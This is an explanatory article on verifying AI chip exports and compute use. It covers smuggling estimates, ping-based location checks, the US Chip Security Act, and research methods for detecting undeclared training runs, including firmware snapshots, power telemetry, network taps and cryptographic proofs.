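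Resale is probably the weakest stage. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A registry entry naming the Indian company would have been out of date soon after the sale, and nobody reading it could have told, because an unreported resale doesn't change the entry. An alert official might still have questioned why a pharmaceutical company was buying so many AI chips.

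Chinese procurement records show the buyers at the end of such chains. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a contract that a state research institute awarded for four Nvidia A100s, although the United States has restricted that chip since October 2022. The supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The contract doesn't show when the chips entered China, but a registry that relied on authorised distributors would have no record of a sale like this.

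A registry could reduce the problem by keeping the last registered owner liable for a chip until someone else accepts it, as some countries do with cars. Honest sellers would then have a strong reason to report sales, but a shell company that dissolves soon after the shipment would not.

The old alternative is to follow the hardware in person. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched over a production run, travelled with the chips and accounted for every sealed crate. This is expensive, and impractical for millions of chips. American officials have secretly hidden tracking devices in a few suspicious shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker follows only the shipment, and it stops being useful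 once someone finds it or unpacks the servers.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about as much computing power as one or two leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. If all the chips matched an H100 and worked together at 40% of full speed, their combined operations would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ in less than a week. However, they are presumably scattered among many buyers.

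Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled are very uncertain because researchers cannot observe what share of smuggling goes undetected. American prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS have built statistical models on these cases to estimate the total. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. The same evidence would imply a total of twice the known amount in the first case and ten times the known amount in the second.

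Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* mentions $2.5 billion in sales of smuggled chips. At about $37,500 each, the average in the Russian case, that would be about 67,000 chips, or 15% of the larger estimate. The two figures may cover different periods and cases, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much smuggling goes undetected. Even 67,000 H100s would be more than enough to train a model well above every current legal threshold.

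### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has five steps.

1. The verifier sets up trusted servers, often called landmarks, at known locations. It also records a public key for each chip, which matches a secret key stored inside the chip.
2. A server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
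4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from the holder of that chip's key, and the fresh random number rules out a recording.
5. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest possible distance and compares the result with the registry.

The conversion is

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

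Suppose the server is in Singapore and the registry lists the chip in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. A reply after 10 milliseconds rules out China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a round trip through fibre would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A radio or laser link through the air could carry the signal about 50% faster, but the round trip would still take 13 milliseconds. The reply doesn't confirm that the chip is in Johor, since it could also be in Jakarta, about 900 km from Singapore. Ruling out a country is often enough for export controls, because the regulator mainly wants to know whether the chip is in a forbidden country.

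Congestion, indirect cable routes and slow processing lengthen the delay, so an owner can make a chip look further away than it is, but not nearer. Verifiers can narrow down its location by repeating the test and keeping the shortest delay, and by using several servers, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

They can also have the servers ping each other to learn what delays are normal in a region. If a 10-millisecond round trip there almost always meant a distance below 600 km, they could use that figure instead of 1,000 km. The estimate would be tighter but no longer physically guaranteed, because an owner with an unusually direct cable could keep a chip more than 600 km away and still achieve a 10-millisecond round trip.

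The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a Chinese location. Ordinary network delays could easily make the reply take longer than that.

### Reading a reply, or a silence

A quick reply proves only that the chip's secret key is within range. If a smuggler moved the chip to Shenzhen and used a computer in Johor to forward the messages, the chip would fail the test because the detour would lengthen the delay. But if the smuggler could extract the key, a cheap computer in Johor could answer in the chip's place. The method's security therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that some owners will have strong reasons to supply false locations.

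Most smugglers would not need to steal a key, because they could disconnect the chip from the internet or block the server's messages. The verifier would then know when the chip last responded and who had it at the time, but not where it went. Honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break down, sit in storage or are behind a badly configured firewall.

Chips that stop responding for harmless reasons could easily outnumber smuggled ones. If a verifier tracks 5 million exported chips and 1% of them stop responding for harmless reasons in a given month, it gets 50,000 false alarms. If smuggling continued at the rate of the larger estimate, fewer than 19,000 chips would go missing in the same month. The verifier can improve this ratio by looking at groups of chips. When a thousand chips at one address stop responding on the same day and don't come back for weeks, a phone call or a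 visit is clearly worthwhile.

A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad never has to move them, so location checks would not detect this. Finding out what a chip is computing requires still other methods.

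### CSET's comparison of the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares pings with the alternatives. It requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, which roughly means that an outsider can check the result, the location is precise enough to be useful, the owner cannot easily fake it, and the verifier can repeat the check. The study covers five categories of method, the last of which has three variants.

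| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and counts the chips | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips in for examination | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's hardware | No |
| Geolocation by satellite (GPS) | Satellite signals fix the position | No |
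| Geolocation by network | The chip's network connections suggest a location | No |
| Geolocation by ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |

Every method marked "no" falls short on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy. For example, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that an owner could fake a video tour by staging it or generating it with AI.

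To compare the two methods that passed, Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is unsurprising, since an inspector has to travel to a site for every check, while a server can repeat a ping for almost nothing. Running so many scenarios guards against wrong guesses about inputs such as the cost of an inspection, but it can't correct for anything the model leaves out. The simulations also compared pings only with inspections, so they don't show whether the same money would do more good if the Bureau spent it on investigators.

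The researchers are cautious about how much location checks would achieve. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have "serious limitations", that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter, and that no enforcement system could prevent smuggling entirely. The main benefit is a supply of leads, which inspectors would still need to follow up on site, for example if a group of chips in Johor stopped responding to pings. CSET recommends that the Bureau start by accepting any method that meets the four criteria. IAPS adds that a check can be worthwhile even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evasion is expensive enough.

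### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of AI chips to check the chips' locations. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a House version followed within days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

Congress now seems likely to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The negotiated text, released on 8 December, contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to the Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). That report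 doesn't name the Act, but *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays Bloomberg, does. The Reuters report also cites Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which the department's November rule already does in part. The bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to both chambers for final votes, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). It still needed the president's signature.

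The details below come from the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version that Representative Huizenga of Michigan proposed for the defence bill in June. Negotiators may have changed them since.

Exported AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted them to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to another country that Commerce names. The text permits four kinds:

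- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification, using secure software or firmware
- any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce finds convincing enough.

The second option is much weaker than the others because it is a declaration by the company that runs the chips. Commerce must first find that the company verifiably controls the chips' operation, repair and disposal, so in practice the option would suit large American cloud companies with data centres abroad. The June text leaves the choice of method to Commerce, which may set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Heritage Foundation, however, argues that companies could choose the method that suits them best.

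| Time after the Act becomes law | What happens | Date if signed on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Commerce issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism | December 2027 |
| 2 years | Commerce reports on possible improvements, then again each year for three years | December 2028 |
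| Up to 2 years after that assessment | Commerce may require the improved mechanisms | As late as December 2030 |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. The first version of the bill gave it 180 days to require mechanisms, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman, who has no legal background, also points out that the word "periodic" in the audit option doesn't require surprise visits. An operator that knows when the inspector is coming could borrow chips to replace the ones it has sold. Checking identity numbers would make this harder, since the borrowed chips would not match the registry.

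The June text loosens a reporting requirement in the March version. In March, Commerce's final rule had to require reports whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. In June, this became something the rule "may include". Without the requirement, a company could learn that the mechanism had failed to confirm the locations of a thousand chips and not report it.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chip. This registry is optional, which Rehman considers a mistake because the records could later help verify an international agreement.

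The Act exempts chips inside the United States and those not meant for data centres. The duty to have a mechanism applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it would apparently not cover a chip already in a Malaysian data centre until that chip is next sold or moved. The Act does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware. It also does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or any other feature that limits how a chip works, so a smuggled chip that stopped responding to location checks would keep running.

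### The dispute over the Act

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

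This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. It is still plausible, because the basic technique needs only a key, a signature and a clock. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Nvidia already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A tool for willing customers is much easier to build than one that has to work against smugglers. The association is right that nobody has tested a tool of the second kind at scale, but that is a better reason to run a trial than to abandon the idea.

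Tech Policy Press objects more broadly that real-time tracking would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. The Act doesn't require real-time tracking, and a check every few weeks could still catch a chip that had left the country. But somebody has to investigate the alerts that even occasional checks produce. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau's resources as extremely constrained. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would require only ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031, and they would also have to write the regulations and process licences. If the Bureau received all 50,000 false alarms in the earlier example, each of the ten would have to handle 5,000 a month, so the companies would have to do most of the sorting themselves.

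The Budget Office estimates that the Act's new mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That figure excludes anything a company must do to get an export licence, because the law doesn't count licence conditions as mandates, so it leaves out most of the cost of adding location checks to licensed chips.

Privacy is also in dispute. Critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read private messages. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, replies that location checks don't let anyone decrypt anything. It adds that companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The first reply is convincing, since a ping reveals a rough distance and none of the data on the chip. The second is less consistent with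 the June text, which lets Commerce keep its own record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. That information is commercially sensitive, and foreign governments may not want Washington to have it. Under the text, Commerce must work out how the rules would apply in countries with strict data laws, and must prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity if it later requires improved mechanisms.

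When the chip measures moved into the defence bill in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American exporters face a different risk, which is that some foreign buyers may prefer untracked chips. The June text allows for this by letting Commerce waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness and enough untracked foreign chips are on the market.

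The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that tracking could increase trade, because better detection of smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. A data centre operator in Malaysia, which has needed a licence for advanced chips since November, might gladly agree to have its chips answer location pings in return for faster approval. But the June version of the bill only asks the Commerce Department for recommendations on loosening the controls, so Malaysian buyers would have to accept tracking without knowing whether they would get anything for it.

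## Checking what declared chips are computing

A location check can show that a thousand chips are still in Johor, but not whether they are running a model for customers or training a new one. To enforce a rule on training, a verifier has to check the operator's declaration of what its chips compute, preferably without seeing the models, data and code that AI companies guard most closely.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into confirming that the declared work ran as described and confirming that the chips did no other work. The second check is needed because even a flawless record of one training run doesn't show whether the operator left out another.

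### Re-running parts of a training run

Shavit's 2023 scheme, from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, works as follows.

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot. The chip keeps only a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the snapshot but nobody can turn back into it.
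2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier receives hashes of the transcript.
3. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them, checking the serial number, reading the stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash on an inspected chip, the developer must produce the training run it came from. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from that run, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks that the result is close to the later one.
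5. If the transcript holds up, the verifier uses it to check how much compute the run used, what data went into it and whether the finished model passes any agreed tests.

The snapshots make it risky to leave a run out of the declaration, because the chips that worked on it still hold hashes that match no declared run. A developer that refuses to explain a hash shows that it has something to hide, as does a company that refuses to show an auditor its accounts.

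Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier repeats only parts. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has 10,000 evenly spaced checkpoints. Each stretch between two checkpoints took 10²¹ FLOP, and repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10²³, or 3% of the original. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could do this in about nine days. The developer would have to store all 10,000 checkpoints, or 30,000 terabytes at three terabytes each. Fewer checkpoints would save storage but make each stretch longer.

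The repeated stretch of training never matches the original exactly, because small rounding differences between machines accumulate. The verifier has to accept an approximate match, which makes forgery easier. The method comes from "proof of learning", a technique for settling who owns a model, and other researchers have already published ways to defeat it. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true training run and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the run cost. No protocol with proven security existed in 2023, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tests for forged code and data among the open research problems.

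The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger doesn't know what to prepare for. It can also require the chip to log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know what the later snapshots will contain. Logging a hash in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist yet.

### How many chips to inspect

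If a fraction f of the chips broke the rules and the verifier inspects n chips at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the chips were used in violation of the rules. Each chip inspected at random then has a 99% chance of being compliant, and the chance that 300 in a row are compliant is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspecting 300 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

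The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, so a sample of 300 works equally well for 10,000 chips and for 10 million, as long as 1% of them broke the rules. But a training run of a given size needs a given number of chips, so the fraction of chips it uses shrinks as the stock grows. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days takes about 3,900 H100s at full speed, which is 3.9% of 100,000 chips but 0.039% of 10 million.

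An inspection can detect the forbidden run only if the chip also holds a snapshot from it. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, so about 5% of the chips that trained for a whole month would hold none. With that correction, a verifier who wants a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end needs the following number of inspections a year.

| Size of the training run | Owner has 100,000 H100s | Owner has 10 million H100s |
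|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspectors could feasibly catch training runs near the European or Californian threshold, but not every run the size of GPT-3. Faster chips make the job harder because each run needs fewer of them. For 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could find a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

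These figures apply only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation. The developer could have stopped in time. A regulator with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have to plan its sampling for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier also needs a complete list of chips to sample from. If ten companies secretly share a run, an inspector who audits only one of them sees a tenth of the chips involved, so an international verifier would have to treat all the companies' chips as a single stock.

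AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit saw no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network. Until somebody found one, the verifier would have to exempt some chips from the snapshots, leaving a gap that sampling can't close. Many of the chips already sold also lack the security features the scheme needs.

### Recognising training from outside

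Researchers have since made progress on distinguishing training from other work. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions; a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights; and an update, which changes them. Inference needs only the forward pass. Memory speed mostly limits how fast the update runs, so the chip briefly draws less power during this part of every step.

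Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used telemetry that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight GPUs working together. The workloads included training, chatbots, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A random forest, a program that takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, classified each run as training or not with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else.

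A 3% false-alarm rate is high when training is rare. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are training, the classifier flags 99 of them along with about 300 other jobs, so three out of four alarms are false. A regulator can set the classifier to flag fewer jobs, but it will then miss more training. Classifiers can still work on new hardware. One developed on a single data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on the others, although those developed on consumer chips often did much worse.

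The telemetry reaches the verifier through software that the operator controls, so it is trustworthy only if tamper-resistant hardware protects it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million readings a second, from 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models that were not in its training data. In both experiments, the detection rate was lower for the hardest disguised workloads, falling below half in the worst cases.

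These classifiers learn from examples of forbidden work, and may fail on kinds their designers did not think of. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a program only on permitted work. This work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, again on a single H200 with a current probe. The program compared new measurements with these recordings and flagged whatever didn't resemble them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it also caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, the shortest of which lasted five seconds, and typically did so within three seconds.

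An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, not necessarily training. When Kimpson ran scientific-style calculations that were not on the permitted list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This is the correct behavior, but it means that inspectors will also visit operators who forget to declare a harmless job.

The monitor also depends heavily on its recordings. Without recordings of an idle chip, it raised an alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, which a verifier would easily notice. Recordings that contain training are more dangerous, because the monitor then learns to accept training and raises no alarm. The verifier therefore has to witness the recording sessions and later test the monitor with work known to be forbidden. When the recordings came from a single day, the monitor falsely flagged 29% of ordinary text generation from other days, so one session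 isn't enough. Kimpson's permitted work came from one small model with 168 million parameters. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to record far more kinds of work, and nobody has tested how well the method handles that variety.

### False alarms across 100,000 GPUs

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is very good for one GPU. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would produce

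100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour

or about 270,000 a day. The 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate could not get through one day's alarms in a year.

The true rate could be much higher or lower. The only alarm came while the chip was idle, and the 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of inference. No alarm occurred during inference, but so short a test can't rule out six alarms an hour on a busy chip.

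Monitoring a random sample of GPUs reduces the number of alarms in proportion to the sample's size. A verifier that monitors 300 random GPUs instead of 100,000 gets about 34 false alarms an hour. If a hidden run uses 1% of the GPUs, the sample still has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Duration helps separate real alarms from false ones. False alarms took up almost none of the monitored time in Kimpson's test, whereas a large training run would keep the alarm on for weeks.

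The verifier can also pool evidence from many chips. At the rate above, about 190 of the 100,000 GPUs would start a false alarm in an average minute. If false alarms are independent, the number would rarely differ from that average by more than about 40, and a training run that started on 1,000 GPUs at once would be obvious. But a software update or a sudden rush of customers could set off thousands of false alarms together, and experiments on a single GPU can't show how often that would happen.

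*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with one power meter that measures the combined draw of an entire facility. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange results, about once a second, so the facility's power draw pulses. The paper's program tracks this pulse even when its rhythm drifts, and needs only a simple meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

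A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a rate of 1% would still mean nearly three false alarms a day. To reduce this, the researchers combined the periods. Each one gets a p-value, the probability that permitted work would look at least as much like training. They convert it into a multiplier,

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

An ordinary period with p = 0.5 gives a multiplier of 0.7, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives 5. The verifier keeps a running product of the multipliers through the day and raises the alarm once it exceeds 1,000. Five suspicious periods in a row are enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. Because the multiplier averages 1 for permitted work, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches, provided the periods are independent.

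In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the combined test raised three false alarms. If real buildings produced false alarms at the same rate, a verifier who monitored 20 of them and restarted the test every day would have to investigate about one a month. The test detected 87% of training runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise the researchers found. That disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a small model.

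All of this is based on simulated data, because facility owners treat their power measurements as proprietary. Real buildings may contain other equipment with a regular cycle, which would trigger the same alarm. A meter for the whole building suits sites that have declared only inference, but it is of little use where the operator may legally train small models, because training them produces similar pulses.

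### Adding up the chip-hours

A verifier doesn't have to identify every job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what each chip did and the verifier confirms as much of it as possible. The verifier then assesses whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a violation.

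For example, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier confirms 90% of them, the chips could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the other 720,000, even at full speed. A hidden run could not have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in that month, but it could have after four such months. The verifier therefore has to confirm a high share of the chip-hours and continue the accounting from month to month.

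An electricity meter looks like a natural check on the total, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that it is a weak one. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same electricity bill fits very different amounts of computing. Their limit on hidden work is

hidden operations ≤ (D × Δr + ΔE) ÷ r

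where D is the number of declared operations, Δr the uncertainty about how much energy each of them used, ΔE the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and r the least energy that a hidden operation could need. The time left over after the declared work sets a second limit, and the smaller of the two applies.

With measurements from Nvidia A100s, the limit in the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is no restriction. It fell to 0.059 in the most favourable case, in which the verifier can also re-run the declared work under known conditions. For a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that fraction would correspond to 590 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about six and a half months at full speed. Even this result assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm, so power readings can make re-running more informative but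 can't replace it.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Checking a computation after it has run always requires a record that the operator can't change. Shavit's scheme stores this record on the chips. Network taps would create the record outside the chips, so they could also work with chips that have no special security features.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap computes hashes of all data passing through and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator must send the original prompts and answers to a separate verification cluster, which reruns the model and checks that the result has the same hash.

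The sampling formula applies here too. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing at least one, however much traffic there is.

Taps on the outside cables are meant to stop anyone from getting a secretly trained model out of the building. They don't show what the chips are doing, so hidden training could still take place inside. The replays also help track how the chips' time was used, because each confirmed answer accounts for some of it.

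Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 100,000 GPUs generating 200 million tokens a second would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, even though the estimate assumes an extremely inefficient format that packs every token separately. At the same price per disk, storing the 10,000 checkpoints in the earlier example would cost a little over €500,000.

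The design is attractive mainly because neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the verifier. The operator can then confirm that only hashes leave the building, but cannot alter them unnoticed.

Nobody has built the device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. It would work only if guards and inspections ensured that the data centre had no other connection to the outside. Even then, in their worst-case estimate, a 200,000-GPU cluster could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding it in normal-looking traffic. Replay can eliminate most of this leakage if AI models give exactly reproducible answers, which they often don't. The paper cites DeepSeek's V4 as evidence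 that a large commercial model can give reproducible answers with little loss of speed.

Baker and colleagues would also place taps between the chips to intercept the data they exchange. This could reveal hidden training directly. But researchers still have to find or design suitable taps and work out how to show from the data that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

### What a cryptographic proof costs

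A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the model or the data, that a computation followed declared steps. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights so that nobody can swap them later. The developer then computes a proof that anybody can check, usually within seconds, without access to the building or a trusted cluster.

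Producing the proof is the slow part. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to cover every intermediate value and uses arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. Memory is another limit. In the paper's own tests, one 13-billion-parameter configuration didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU and needed an 80-gigabyte one.

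If the same ratio held for a full training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 7 million H100-hours, the proof would take 7 billion H100-hours, or eight years on 100,000 H100s. Proving a random 0.1% of the steps would take about 7 million H100-hours, as much as the training itself. Re-running the same 0.1% in a trusted cluster would take only 7,000, so a developer would prefer the proof only if it were extremely worried about its secrets.

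Proofs of inference are getting faster to produce. Xia and colleagues list one company's figure of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, about 20 times as fast per token as the 13-billion-parameter example, though the settings differ. They list no comparable figure for training. However quickly it can be produced, a proof certifies only the computation that the developer chose to prove. It doesn't show that the remaining chips were idle, so the verifier would still have to account for their hours.

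Secure areas inside the chip are a much faster alternative, but both sides have to trust the manufacturer. Nvidia's H100 has one that can confirm what code is running without revealing it. Ansari considers it suitable for checks on single GPUs, but not yet for a frontier training run across a whole cluster.

### Access and trade secrets

The methods differ widely in what they reveal and in how much access they require.

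| Method | What the verifier sees | Access needed | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and re-running | Hashes, and whether the re-run matched | Special firmware, inspections of sampled chips, a trusted cluster | None of the complete scheme |
| Built-in telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | Protected readings from every monitored chip | 8 GPUs |
| Current probe | A detailed trace of one chip's current | A guarded probe on every monitored chip | 1 GPU |
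| Facility power meter | The building's power draw | A guarded meter on the supply | Simulation |
| Network taps | Hashes, and whether the replay matched | Taps on all outside cables, guards, a verification cluster | Simulation |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The proof and the commitments | None to the building | Single steps of a 13-billion-parameter model |

A hash hides data only if the verifier can't guess it. A hash of a single word gives no protection, because the verifier could hash every word in the dictionary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover a typical sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month, and recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

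Electrical current probes are simple, but they could leak a company's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used similar measurements to reconstruct the design of neural networks and even their weights. A company might reasonably refuse a probe that takes ten million readings a second. The verifier could offer a slower one, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings. Their experiment didn't address whether a probe that slow would still leak valuable secrets.

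Re-running raises the hardest problem, because the real model and data have to go into the trusted cluster. Both sides would inspect the cluster's hardware beforehand and cut it off from every outside network, and only the verdict would come out. The developer has to trust that the cluster won't leak a model worth billions, and the verifier has to trust that the developer hasn't rigged it to approve everything. The cluster's chips must also resemble the originals closely enough to reproduce the results, so the two sides would have to replace them with each new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order" between rival states.

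They expect most of the mechanisms in their survey to need years of research, but point out that giving the verifier more access can often make up for missing technology. For instance, if an operator temporarily let the verifier see its code, the verifier would have correctly labelled examples of that operator's workloads, which should make a classifier considerably more reliable.

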